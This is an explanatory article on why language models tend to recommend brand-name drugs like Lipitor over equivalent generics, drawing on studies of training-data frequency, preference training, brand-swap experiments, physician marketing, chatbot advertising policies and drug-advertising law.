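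One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took part in both drug studies. The advertisements did not clearly affect it. It was also one of the five models in the simulated-patient study, where the average product concentration was 97.5 per cent. Even if the other four models had scored 100 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 must have scored at least 87.5 per cent. The studies set different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can name the same product nearly every time without an advertisement, even if advertisements do not clearly affect it.

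## Why models settle on familiar names

A model can end up naming Lipitor almost every time even if nobody intended it. The most likely explanation starts with its training text, where some product names appear far more often than others.

### From a common word to a fixed answer

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. If "Lipitor" follows phrases such as "a medicine containing atorvastatin" more often than any other product name does, the model makes fewer errors by giving "Lipitor" a higher probability, regardless of the tablet's quality.

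Several papers show that some names appear far more often than others in training text. One of them, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), gives counts for 215 countries and territories in one open model's training text. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, and most appear rarely. As a result, models recall names in proportion to their frequency and recall rare ones poorly, an effect that *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) calls corpus salience.

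Proportional recall would not by itself produce a product concentration of 97.5 per cent, unless one product also had about 97.5 per cent of the mentions. Something has to widen the lead, and later training is a good candidate. Developers show the model pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and adjust it towards the preferred answers. In the standard mathematical description, the ideal result is

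new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where ∝ means "proportional to", the reward measures how much the raters like an answer, and β limits how far the model may move from where it started. Raters tend to like text that sounds familiar, a habit that researchers call typicality bias. Suppose they give a familiarity bonus of α times the logarithm of the old probability, and have no other reason to prefer one product. The formula then becomes

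new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

An exponent above 1 widens every gap. The software that picks the final words has a setting called temperature, and it raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by that temperature. A temperature below 1 therefore widens the gaps again, and near zero the software always picks the most likely option.

The numbers in this example are invented. A model chooses between Lipitor and generics from three companies, with α/β equal to 2. The temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, then close to zero.

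| Stage | Lipitor | Each of three generics |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from text | 40% | 20% |
| After training on preferences | 73% | 9% |
| With temperature 0.5 | 96% | 1.5% |
| With temperature near zero | 100% | 0% |

A lead of two to one has become eight to one, then 64 to one, then total.

Some evidence suggests that training matters more than the temperature setting. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. After preference training, for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing. Liu attributed this narrowing to the probabilities the model had learned. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that traces part of the narrowing to human raters' preference for familiar text.

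Favoring familiar text does not always mean favoring the most famous brand, however. Parikh followed three open models through each stage of training and found that preference training moved their picks away from the market leader by 11 to 24 percentage points. The training data contained almost no brands. Only three of the 260,000 answer pairs for one model had a preferred answer that named the brand models now tend to pick. Parikh suspects that the models used as raters passed on a general preference for specialist choices.

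That seriously complicates the account above, since the middle step could shrink a famous brand's lead as easily as widen it. But in the 16 consumer categories where models in general stayed with the market leader, preference training did not reduce the leader's share. Atorvastatin may be more like those categories, because no generic has an enthusiast following like the one Brooks has among runners.

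### Counting names in the training text

Most companies keep their training text secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text behind its OLMo models, so outsiders can count the names in it. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted 2,000 names, including 400 products, in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of this text. It also had two OLMo models judge which of two names was more popular. For products, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the counts, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

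The researchers conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia traffic. Their published correlations don't establish this, because they compare the text counts with the judgements and with Wikipedia traffic, but don't compare the judgements with Wikipedia traffic. The sample also inflates the correlation, because it includes only the 200 most frequent and 200 least frequent names of each type, and any sensible measure would differ between those groups. Among the 200 most frequent products alone, the correlation drops to 0.43.

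Evidence from medicine supports this. In *LABEL*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) compared facts about the conditions a drug treats with facts about the conditions that make it dangerous. They used the same 574 drugs for both, so that a drug's fame could not affect the result. Wikipedia articles named 20 per cent of the sampled conditions that a drug treats and 10 per cent of those that make it dangerous. The researchers also tested five models of different sizes from one family. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose by 18.3 points on the conditions a drug treats and by 5 points on those that make it dangerous.

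When Rayeed and colleagues gave models a passage that stated the answer, the models used both kinds of fact equally well. This makes a shortage of text a better explanation than the possibility that facts about danger are harder to learn. The study covered diseases, not product names, so it supports the general mechanism more than its application to Lipitor.

Making models bigger doesn't seem to remove the tendency. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that a bias towards popular answers in multiple-choice questions remained strong across a 64-fold range of model sizes.

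### The same page under an invented name

*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026), from a team at the Politecnico di Milano, tested the effect of changing a product's name, which none of the studies above did. It covered consumer goods and services. The researchers gave models a shopping question in Italian and five product pages, and asked for a ranking. They kept four pages the same and changed only the names on the fifth. In a question about running shoes, for example, the fifth page came from ASICS, and other versions carried the names of Nike, Mizuno or "Kervino", a brand that doesn't exist.

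The experiment covered 24 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. Four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Perplexity's Sonar and DeepSeek v3.2) produced 38,400 rankings without searching the web. The experiment varied the order of the pages because models tend to favour whatever comes first.

The page's average rank fell from 3.21 out of 5 under its real name to 3.65 under an invented one, a drop of 0.44 places (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.69). All four models ranked it lower under the invented name, from 0.24 places lower for DeepSeek to 0.57 for GPT-5.5. Replacing the product's name caused about a third of the drop, and replacing the brand's name caused the rest.

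How famous the brand was mattered much less. With the same invented product name, the page ranked only 0.05 places higher under a better-known real brand than under a lesser-known one, a difference that chance could easily explain. It ranked 0.19 places higher under the lesser-known real brand than under the invented one. Models seem to have ranked the page higher when the brand was familiar, with little further gain when it was very famous.

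In a second part of the study, Monaco and colleagues put 80 shopping questions to three of the models without supplying any pages, and collected 19,200 answers. A brand that Italians looked up ten times as often as another on Google appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred. Allowing web searches made no difference, partly because the models could include brand names in their own search terms. When GPT-5.5 mentioned one of the most popular travel brands, the name was already in its first search 45 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the least popular brands.

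The two results are consistent if fame mainly makes models more likely to name a brand unprompted. Once Nike and Mizuno are both listed, Nike's greater fame adds little. The models in the simulated-patient study had to supply product names themselves, so great fame could have helped there even though it did not in the ranking experiment. The shopping answers are weaker evidence, though, because popular brands may also be better or easier to buy.

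### Ten identical moisturisers

A shift of 0.44 places is far from near-total dominance, but the pages in Milan differed in many ways besides the name, while equivalent tablets hardly differ at all. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested a case much closer to that of equivalent tablets. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product was from a real brand such as CeraVe, and the other nine were from invented brands.

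The models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials. With no preference, they would have chosen it in about 67. The temperature was 0.7, which allows variety, so their preference must have been strong rather than a narrow lead that the software exaggerated. A smaller test with charging cables and batteries gave the same result for Anker and Duracell.

Chu and Hou then paired the real brand with a single invented rival and gradually improved the rival. With equal specifications, the rival won about 4 to 6 per cent of the time. With a rating about a tenth of a star higher, it won 64 per cent of the time. They estimate that the two would have won equally often if the rival had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3 per cent lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. These figures are approximate because the researchers drew a straight line between the points they tested.

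Claude was a large exception to the average. With the smallest rating advantage, the rival won 92 per cent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83 per cent with Gemini, but only 22 per cent with Claude. Even larger rating advantages never raised the rival's share above about 43 per cent with Claude, so the known brand's lead shrank but did not disappear. Claude is also one of the five models in the simulated-patient study.

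Chu and Hou describe the brand as a tiebreaker. In a further test, real and invented brands both ranked first when their specifications were excellent and near the bottom when they were poor. With middling specifications, the real brand had an average rank of 1.5 and the invented ones 5.6. Invented clinical evidence had a similar effect to a better rating. A rival whose description cited a made-up trial won 73 per cent of paired comparisons, but when all nine rivals in a list made such claims, the claims no longer distinguished them and the real brand won 94 per cent of the time.

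### From moisturisers to tablets

There is almost no clinical reason to choose one AB-coded atorvastatin tablet over another. If the prompt also gives no prices, a recognisable name may be the only basis for choosing. If so, a concentration of 97.5 per cent could occur even if models don't rate Lipitor highly.

The tiebreaker account also implies that price information could change the choice. A 7.3 per cent discount was enough to bring an unknown moisturiser level with a familiar one, and a pharmacy pays over 99 per cent less for generic atorvastatin 80 mg than for Lipitor. But according to Wanjek, the models in the drug study shifted only somewhat towards cheaper products when the researchers asked for them. The models may have lacked price information, or their preference for the brand may have been stronger than the skincare results suggest.

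Skincare is an imperfect guide to drugs, mainly because the rival brands were invented, whereas generic makers such as Teva and Accord are real companies that appear in plenty of training text. Chu and Hou argue that their result isn't just a penalty for unknown names, because a tiny advantage overcame it and because Anker was harder to displace than Duracell. That evidence rules out a large, uniform penalty but not a small one, which would be enough to decide an exact tie. The Milan experiment also found that even obscure real brands beat invented ones. A test with real generic makers might therefore produce well short of 670 wins out of 670.

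A trusted name is also better evidence of quality for skin creams than for AB-coded tablets. Creams with similar ingredients can differ in formula, and buyers can't easily judge them beforehand, whereas the FDA has already rated the tablets therapeutically equivalent to the brand-name drug. Finally, the skincare models chose from a list, while the drug models had to name products themselves, which probably favors famous names even more.

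### Other explanations for the drug result

Medical writing could produce the same preference without any advertising. The trials that support a new drug use the original maker's product, since no generic exists yet. Journals mostly call the drug by its ingredient name, but an author who specifies a product will often mean the original. Habit keeps brand names in use afterwards. GaBI Online's *Factors influencing the use of trade and generic names* notes that they persist in clinical practice even though academic medical centres teach the generic names. This explanation is compatible with the frequency account and adds a reason for the frequency that has more to do with medical custom than with marketing.

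Generics are further handicapped by sharing a name. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collection of text contains "atorvastatin" 9,000 times and "Lipitor" 1,000 times, and that only 250 of the atorvastatin mentions identify a maker, split among 11 companies. A model asked for an ingredient will produce "atorvastatin". If it is asked for a product, only 1,250 mentions are relevant, and 80 per cent of them are of Lipitor, even though the generic name is nine times as common overall.

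This explanation is appealing because it also accounts for the open-ended answers about mental health, where models mostly wrote "sertraline" and seldom "Zoloft" alone. But it fails if the researchers grouped generics by name, because the generic would then have had a very common name and not that disadvantage.

Poor knowledge of the available products is another possible reason. In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o in 2025 to list every form and strength of 290 drugs available in the United States. Its list was fully correct for 138 of them, or 48 per cent. On average it left out 1.2 items per drug and invented 1.1. It made about six errors per drug for those with more than ten forms and strengths, and fewer than one for those with under five.

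GPT-4o is now an old model, and the test didn't ask about manufacturers, but the results still make it plausible that models lack a reliable list of generic products and fall back on a familiar name. Outdated knowledge would also explain why some recommended products were no longer on sale, as Pace reported, and why the models overlooked newer ones. But gaps in knowledge alone would tend to produce scattered mistakes. Producing the same answer 97.5 per cent of the time also requires a dominant name.

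The wording of the request must explain some of the preference for brand names, but it doesn't explain why models would consistently choose the same brand when an ingredient is sold under several.

Overlapping training text is the obvious explanation for the agreement between the five models, since companies that collect text from the public web will gather many of the same pages. Models can also influence one another. GPT-4o had rated the answers used for preference training of one of the open models Parikh studied, and that training moved the model's picks 8 points towards the brands GPT-4o recommends (90 per cent interval 2 to 14).

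Neither influence is needed to explain why the models agree. Most ingredients have one original brand, so five models that independently favoured originals would nearly always choose the same name. The models' agreement is more informative where an ingredient has several brands, or where they all chose the same company's generic.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

These accounts overlap, and several could be true at once. They do make different predictions.

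| Explanation | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training text | Train small models on text in which two similar brands appear more or less often | Each model favours the brand it saw more often |
| Medical writing | Train similar models with and without journals, textbooks and drug labels | The original brand's lead shrinks without them |
| Generics share a name | Compare generics that have their own trade names with those that don't | Generics with trade names do much better |
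| Poor knowledge of products | Supply a complete, current product list without prices | The brand's lead mostly disappears |
| Wording of the request | Keep the ingredient fixed but ask for a prescription instead of three products | Brand names become much less common |
| Shared training text | Compare models trained on collections with little overlap | The models agree less often |

Researchers should first give models a list of brand-name and generic products without prices. If the models still chose Lipitor, the main reason could not be that they don't know which generics exist. Adding prices afterwards would show whether the models relied on the name only when the products otherwise seemed equal.

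Researchers can already do part of this work. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, counts those names in OLMo 3's training text and finds that some never appear. Researchers could count product names the same way, give OLMo the simulated patients' cases, and check whether the product named most often in the training text usually comes first in its answers. They can't do this for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the companies' help. Counting would also give only another correlation. The stronger test is to change how often the names appear and retrain the model, as *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* did for other kinds of name.

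### What a link with Google and Wikipedia can't settle

The link Ueda described between the favoured products and their online visibility fits nearly all of these explanations. Products that people write about a lot tend to have Wikipedia pages and to appear often in training text. Mozafari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between how often products appeared in OLMo's training text and how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. Wikipedia is also a common source of training text. Age and a distinctive name also make a brand more visible, whatever its maker spends on promotion.

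A correlation between Google rank and models' preference for brand names is poor evidence that marketing caused the preference, because medical custom would produce the same correlation. Suppose the correlation is 90 per cent likely under either explanation. Finding it then doesn't change the odds between them.

The advertisement experiments changed only the prompt, so they don't test whether past marketing affected what models learned. Researchers could look for that effect by comparing brands of similar age and sales whose makers spent very different amounts on promotion.

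## Drug marketing in practice: doctors and commercial chatbots

Researchers know much more about how drug marketing affects doctors than about how it affects language models. The evidence on doctors is useful for judging a chatbot's advice because the usual alternative is advice from a doctor, and drug companies spend most of their US marketing budget on health professionals.

### A meal worth less than $20

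The best-known study, *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016), linked two sets of American records for 2013. One was Open Payments, a federal database in which drug companies must report what they give to doctors. The other listed the prescriptions that Medicare covered. In each of four drug classes, the study compared doctors who had accepted a meal promoting the most prescribed brand-name drug with doctors who had not.

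The sample was 279,669 doctors. According to TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe Certain Brand-name Drugs*, this was everyone who wrote more than 20 prescriptions in one of the drug classes. At most 23 per cent of them took payments, because there were only 63,524 payments, though the study's abstract could be read to mean that all of them did. Meals made up 95 per cent of the payments, and the average value was under $20.

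The results are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Rosuvastatin (Crestor) made up 8.8 per cent of statin prescriptions, so the odds of a doctor choosing it were 8.8 to 91.2, or 0.096. Doctors who had one meal had odds 1.18 times as high, or 0.114, which equals 10.2 per cent of statin prescriptions.

| Promoted drug | Average share of its class | Odds ratio with one meal | Share this implies |
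|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin (cholesterol) | 8.8% | 1.18 | 10.2% |
| Nebivolol (blood pressure) | 3.3% | 1.70 | 5.5% |
| Olmesartan (blood pressure) | 1.6% | 1.52 | 2.4% |
| Desvenlafaxine (depression) | 0.6% | 2.18 | 1.3% |

The last column is approximate because the averages already include the doctors who had meals. Desvenlafaxine had by far the largest odds ratio, but by this estimate it gained less than one prescription in a hundred. Doctors who had more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs at even higher rates.

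DeJong and colleagues call this an association, not a cause. A sales representative has good reason to take lunch to a doctor who already likes the product. This is a serious problem because the meals took place between August and December 2013 but the prescriptions came from the whole year, so many were written before the recorded meal. The dates could also make a real effect look smaller, because a doctor who had a sponsored lunch in June and none afterwards would count as having had none.

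### Separating influence from selection

A later study, *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin*, addressed the order of events by comparing payments to 102,590 doctors in 2016 with their prescribing in 2017. It matched paid doctors with unpaid doctors who, based on their recorded characteristics, had been about equally likely to receive a payment. In 2017 the paid doctors averaged 57.8 more insulin claims than the unpaid doctors, and their insulin claims cost $22,111 more per doctor.

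The researchers also measured how much each doctor's prescribing had changed since 2016, and found that the paid doctors gained only 2.4 claims and $1,209. About 96 per cent of the gap in claims already existed in the year of the payments. Some of that older gap may be the effect of the 2016 payments themselves, or of earlier ones, so 2.4 claims probably underestimates the effect of payments. But the full gap of 57.8 claims, the kind of figure a study without this second comparison would report, is almost certainly too high an estimate.

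*Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* covered 667,278 Medicare prescribers and found that those who took any industry payment were more likely to prescribe brand-name drugs and tended to prescribe generic alternatives less. The link was stronger when the payment came from the drug's own maker. This suggests that a general preference for expensive medicines doesn't fully explain the link, but representatives could still be choosing doctors who already like their particular drug.

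*Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review, describes research by Sondergaard and colleagues that followed general practitioners through a series of sales visits. The odds of favouring the marketed drug were 2.39 times as high after the first visit and rose by a further factor of 1.51 after the second. The third visit made no clear difference. This pattern suggests that the visits persuaded doctors, but Sondergaard and colleagues could not rule out that representatives had chosen practices that were already receptive.

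In the District of Columbia, prescriptions averaged $114 each from prescribers who took gifts worth less than $500 a year, and $85 from those who took none. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* argues that even if companies target doctors who already prescribe expensive drugs, the gifts help to maintain the habit. That doesn't follow, because those doctors might have prescribed the same drugs without the gifts.

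The most convincing evidence of a causal effect comes from hospitals that restricted sales visits. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin et al., 2017) examined 19 such teaching hospitals in the United States. The promoted drugs' market share averaged about 19 per cent before the restrictions, and fell by 1.67 percentage points compared with similar doctors elsewhere. Marketing to doctors therefore very probably influences what they prescribe, but the effect is modest.

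Nearly all of this research concerns the choice between different active ingredients, rather than between brand-name and generic versions of the same drug. None of DeJong's four drugs had a generic on the American market in 2013, so a doctor who avoided Crestor was choosing a different statin. Even *Association of Industry Payments to Physicians With the Prescribing of Brand-name Statins*, whose title sounds closest to the chatbot question, used Medicare prescriptions from 2011, when generic atorvastatin was not available until 30 November. Of the 2,444 Massachusetts doctors in that study, 37 per cent had received industry payments, and the share of brand-name statins they prescribed rose by just 0.1 percentage points for every $1,000 received.

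### Comparing chatbots with doctors

A fair test of a chatbot compares it with real prescribers, who have their own habits and commercial influences. The existing figures can't be compared directly because they measure different choices. Doctors were choosing which statin to prescribe, and a meal was associated with about one extra Crestor prescription in a hundred. The models in the simulated-patient study were choosing between manufacturers' versions of a statin, and they put one product first 97.5 per cent of the time.

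A better comparison would give doctors and models the same written cases and record the drug name each puts on the prescription, before any pharmacist changes it. Researchers could then use Open Payments to identify the doctors who had taken money from the brand's maker. If the models named brands no more often than the unpaid doctors did, the complaint about chatbots would be much weaker.

Even then, doctors and chatbots would differ in two ways. First, doctors' preferences vary, and most doctors in DeJong's sample had no recorded meal from a drug company, whereas a widely used model's preference is the same in every conversation. Second, American patients can look up a doctor's payments from drug companies in a public database, but that database would not ordinarily record a company's purchase of chatbot advertising, because no doctor is paid.

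### What ChatGPT's advertising rules allow

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, that it would test ads on adults in the United States on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month plans. The test began on 9 February. By 11 August, the ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Subscribers to the more expensive plans don't see ads, and free users can switch them off if they accept lower usage limits.

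OpenAI has since relaxed its rule on health. In January it ruled out advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". Its current *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, bar advertisements from conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. The January wording plainly covered a question about how Lipitor differs from generic atorvastatin, but the current wording may not, because the question mentions nobody's condition. Outsiders can't predict whether advertisements could appear beside it, because OpenAI decides case by case from the content and context of the conversation, and an educational framing does not automatically make a conversation eligible.

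The policy also limits American health advertisers to nine categories, including hospitals, health insurance, medical tests and dietary supplements, in which OpenAI may approve them individually. The categories exclude both prescription and over-the-counter medicines, so under the present rules Viatris, which has owned Lipitor since 2020, should not be able to buy an advertisement for it. Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare advertising.

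OpenAI permits disease awareness campaigns, which describe a condition and urge people to see a doctor without naming a drug. Drug companies often pay for these campaigns when they sell a treatment for the condition. OpenAI forbids policy advocacy in the campaigns but has no stated ban on drug companies as sponsors.

Jasmine Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, reported on 24 November that WebMD Ignite, a healthcare marketing company, had begun running advertising campaigns in ChatGPT for American health systems. The first promotes heart care at an academic medical centre. Hospital advertisements give OpenAI income that depends on people's interest in their health, although they don't favour one drug over another.

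OpenAI says advertising does not affect what ChatGPT recommends. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems, appear below the answer with a label, and are not shown to the model by default. This is an important difference from the controlled experiment Shryock reported, in which models were given the advertisement before choosing a treatment.

One exception is that a user can press "Ask ChatGPT" on an advertisement, which shares it with the model. OpenAI says advertisers still have no influence on the reply. They don't control it, but in the experiment an advertisement in the prompt was enough to shift the choices of OpenAI's models. OpenAI keeps medicines out of its advertising, but the concern applies to products such as supplements and health devices.

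Outsiders could test the claim of independence without OpenAI's help. They could send the same several hundred health questions from free accounts with advertisements switched on and from free accounts with them switched off, then compare the products named in the answers. A consistent difference would need an explanation.

### Free tools for doctors

Chatbots for professionals have much looser rules. OpenEvidence, a Miami company, offers doctors a free chatbot that answers clinical questions and cites medical journals. More than half of American physicians use it regularly, according to a *New York Times* article that the Miami Herald ran as *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026). They asked it 30 million questions in May 2026, nearly twice as many as six months earlier.

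Doctors see advertisements, many from drug companies, during the roughly five seconds they wait for a reply. The company told the newspaper that this happens on 5 per cent of questions, which amounts to 1.5 million questions a month. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence's $12B Valuation?* (2026) reported that drug advertising had pushed the company's annualised revenue above $100 million. If advertising supplied nearly all of that revenue, advertisers were paying about $5.50 for each question that carried an advertisement, at May's volume. The revenue figure is some months older than the volume figure, so the price was probably higher. Either way, it is not far below the cost of the lunches DeJong studied.

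OpenEvidence says the separation between its answers and its advertisements is "impenetrable" and the two systems are fully unconnected. Its advertising policy dates from August 2024. *OpenEvidence* (Martyniuk and McNeil, 2026), a review by two University of Toronto library staff, still cited that version as current in April 2026. The company requires advertisements to be clearly marked, but it accepts "native advertisements", which are made to resemble the material around them. It bans advertisements for alcohol, tobacco and weapons, among other categories, but not for prescription drugs.

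Keeping advertisements completely separate from a chatbot's answers would protect only the answers. A doctor who reads about a new anticoagulant while waiting for advice on a patient with a clot still sees the advertisement when choosing a treatment, an opportunity sales representatives never had. This is traditional marketing to doctors, so studies of meals and sales visits are a better guide to its likely effect than experiments on language models. No published study has yet measured that effect.

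Outsiders would also find it difficult to check whether advertising had influenced the answers. When Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence the same question about cervical screening a month apart, the first report had 13 references and the second had 23. Because the replies vary this much, an auditor would need to repeat the same question many times to show that a new advertiser had changed the answers.

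EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reports that Doximity, a professional network for doctors, also accepts targeted drug advertisements, while the reference service UpToDate does not. Martyniuk and McNeil's comparison lists UpToDate at $579 a year, so the doctor or someone else has to pay to avoid the advertisements.

OpenEvidence will connect its chatbot to any certified electronic record system in the United States without a licence or integration fee, Fred Pennic reported on 4 December 2026 in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*. Six months after launch at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, more than 60 per cent of queries drew on the patient's record. The announcement does not specify whether doctors will see drug advertisements inside the record system. Hospitals should settle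 this in the contract, because advertisers would value a place beside the prescription form more than almost any other.

### Selling visibility

A drug company that can't buy a place in a chatbot's answers can still try to influence them. Marketing agencies now offer to help, usually calling the service generative engine optimisation. The agency asks several chatbots a set of questions, counts how often the client's product appears, and notes which web pages the chatbots cite. It then rewrites the client's pages to make them easy for a model to quote, and tries to place articles on the sites that chatbots cite most.

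EMARKETER warns drug brands that they risk being left out of doctors' searches if their information isn't "current, accurate, and highly visible" in AI tools. In support, it cites survey figures, including that 12 per cent of clinicians say AI influences their decisions significantly and 61 per cent say it does to some degree. In *The invisible influencer*, an article from the agency group Omnicom Health, Everson (2026) urges companies to ask how visible their evidence is when AI tools answer scientific questions.

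Some of this work is useful. A chatbot that cites an up-to-date drug label is better than one that repeats a forum post, and the models in the simulated-patient study sometimes recommended products no longer on sale. But the agencies are selling a service, and they have little evidence that it works. The simulated-patient study did not test whether making a product more prominent changes the recommendation. An index of AI visibility that the public relations firm 5W published in June 2026 deserves the same caution, because a firm that sells publicity benefits when clients worry about their ranking.

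The trade is likely to widen the gap between brands and generics. Only Lipitor's owner gains when a chatbot uses the name "Lipitor", so it can justify the expense. If Teva paid to make "atorvastatin" more prominent, Accord, Apotex and every other maker would benefit equally, so none of them has much reason to be the first to pay.

There appears to be no independent audit of the sources that chatbots cite on medicines, which would show how much of their information comes from drug companies. The closest study is *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026), which tested whether three consumer chatbots could find the studies behind 20 new reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence. Seven of the reviews concerned drugs or biological treatments. The researchers chose reviews published after the models' training data ended, so the chatbots could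 not recall them from training, and ran each question in a fresh anonymous session. The same method could work for an audit of commercial sources if the auditor dropped the researchers' instruction to rely on original studies, leaving the chatbots free to cite a manufacturer's website.

### Where drug advertising law applies

American and European law differ most on advertising to patients. The United States allows companies to advertise prescription drugs to the public and the European Union forbids it, both under laws written without chatbots in mind.

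| Situation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled prescription-drug advertisement shown to a patient | Legal if it meets FDA rules on content | Banned |
| The same advertisement shown only to doctors | Legal if it meets FDA rules on content | Legal if it includes the required product information |
| Secret payment to favour a brand in answers to patients | Probably illegal under several laws | Illegal |
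| Chatbot favours a brand without payment | Outside the drug-advertising rules | Probably not advertising, but unsettled |

The main American statute covers advertisements that a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues "or causes to be issued". These advertisements must summarise the drug's side effects and effectiveness, and printed ones must give the generic name in type at least half as large as the brand name. A magazine advertisement for Vyvanse must therefore include its generic name, "lisdexamfetamine". If no drug company caused a chatbot to write only "Vyvanse", the answer doesn't break these rules, because the chatbot's developer doesn't make or distribute the drug.

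In 2014 draft guidance, the FDA treated companies as responsible for online promotion they control or influence, which would include a chatbot answer that a drug company had paid for. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a chatbot company that presents a paid recommendation as neutral.

Practice Fusion, which supplied doctors with free electronic health records funded partly by advertising, is a close precedent. It took nearly $1 million from an opioid manufacturer and let the manufacturer help design an alert that appeared while doctors were treating patients in pain. In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil cases, mainly under the law against kickbacks in federal health programmes. That law forbids paying anyone to recommend a product that Medicare or Medicaid will pay for, and it does not require the recommendation to come from a person.

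American law is hardest to apply when a drug company influences a chatbot's answer without paying for it. Suppose a company rewrites its website so that chatbots will quote it, and a chatbot repeats the benefits but omits the side effects. The website has to follow the FDA's rules, but it is unclear whether the company "caused" the answer. The chatbot's developer might claim protection under Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for information that others provide. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers text that a model generates.

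EU law defines the advertising of medicines as information or inducement "designed to promote" their prescription, supply, sale or consumption, and member states must ban advertising of prescription drugs to the general public. When a model uses the name "Lipitor" because the word was common in its training text, its answer isn't designed to promote the drug. But a developer can't rely only on its independence from the manufacturer. In the Damgaard case of 2009, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person with no connection to the manufacturer can still be advertising a medicine, and left national courts to judge each case on its facts.

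In a second judgment, from 2011, the court allowed the drug company MSD to put the official leaflets for its prescription medicines online, because readers had to look for them and the company had not altered the text. The court warned that a manufacturer who selects or rewrites the information may be advertising. Chatbot users also look for their answers, but a chatbot nearly always selects and rewrites the information. The judgment concerned a manufacturer, and it is unclear how far its reasoning extends to AI companies.

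Since 2022, EU consumer law has banned businesses from giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher ranking. A chatbot that searches for products on a consumer's behalf probably falls under that rule. But disclosing the payment would not make a paid recommendation of a prescription drug legal, because the ban on advertising such drugs to the public also covers labelled advertisements.

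## Remedies that have been tested

The only direct test so far of a remedy for brand preference in drug advice comes from the simulated-patient study, in which researchers told the models to prioritize cheaper or generic products. According to Wanjek, the recommendations shifted "somewhat" but stayed concentrated on a limited set of products. Wanjek gives no figures and JST doesn't mention the test, so the size of the shift is unclear.

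If a model switched from always naming Lipitor to always naming one cheap generic, its recommendations would be just as concentrated as before, so continued concentration doesn't mean that the instruction failed. Judging the instruction requires comparing the share of brand-name drugs, or the cost of the chosen products, before and after it was added.

Even an instruction that worked perfectly would help only the people who gave it, and patients who ask for a generic already know that one exists. Patients who have heard only of Lipitor have the most to gain, but they will ask about it by that name and have no reason to mention price. A developer could apply the instruction to every conversation by putting it in the system prompt, but it would still only partly shift the model's answers. It also wouldn't provide information about prices or which products pharmacies can still order.

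### Looking the products up

The researchers suggested combining AI systems with trusted drug information and human oversight, which Wanjek reports "may help". 24 Канал went further, writing that models are safe to use only with verified databases and professional supervision.

For an American patient who needs atorvastatin 80 mg, a database connection could work like this:

1. Software searches the FDA's register of approved products for that ingredient, strength and form, and keeps the products that the FDA rates as interchangeable. Lipitor and the AB-coded generic tablets stay on the list, and the liquid Atorvaliq drops out.
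2. It removes products that are no longer sold. This would deal with the error Pace reported, provided that somebody keeps the database current.
3. It attaches a price to each remaining product. This could be the pharmacy's acquisition cost or, better for the patient, the payment due under the insurer's formulary.
4. It picks the cheapest product, unless the patient has a reason to need another one, such as an allergy to an inactive ingredient.
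5. The language model explains the result in plain English.

The fourth step matters most because a program that sorts by price will always put the six-cent tablet above Lipitor, whereas a language model choosing from the same list may still lean towards the familiar name. Federal acquisition costs don't distinguish between generic makers, so a program using them could usually be no more specific than "atorvastatin 80 mg, any AB-coded generic", which is the right answer for most patients.

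Some medical AI systems already look up information. *MedAI* (2025) describes one called TxAgent, which is built around a small Llama model. When someone asks about a drug's side effects in pregnancy, for example, the model restates the question, and the system compares the restated question with descriptions of the available search functions. The model then writes a search request, a separate program runs it, and the model uses the result to decide whether to search again.

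A model that chooses its own searches may never check drug prices if the patient doesn't mention money. A developer who wants the model to recommend cheaper drugs would have to make the price search compulsory.

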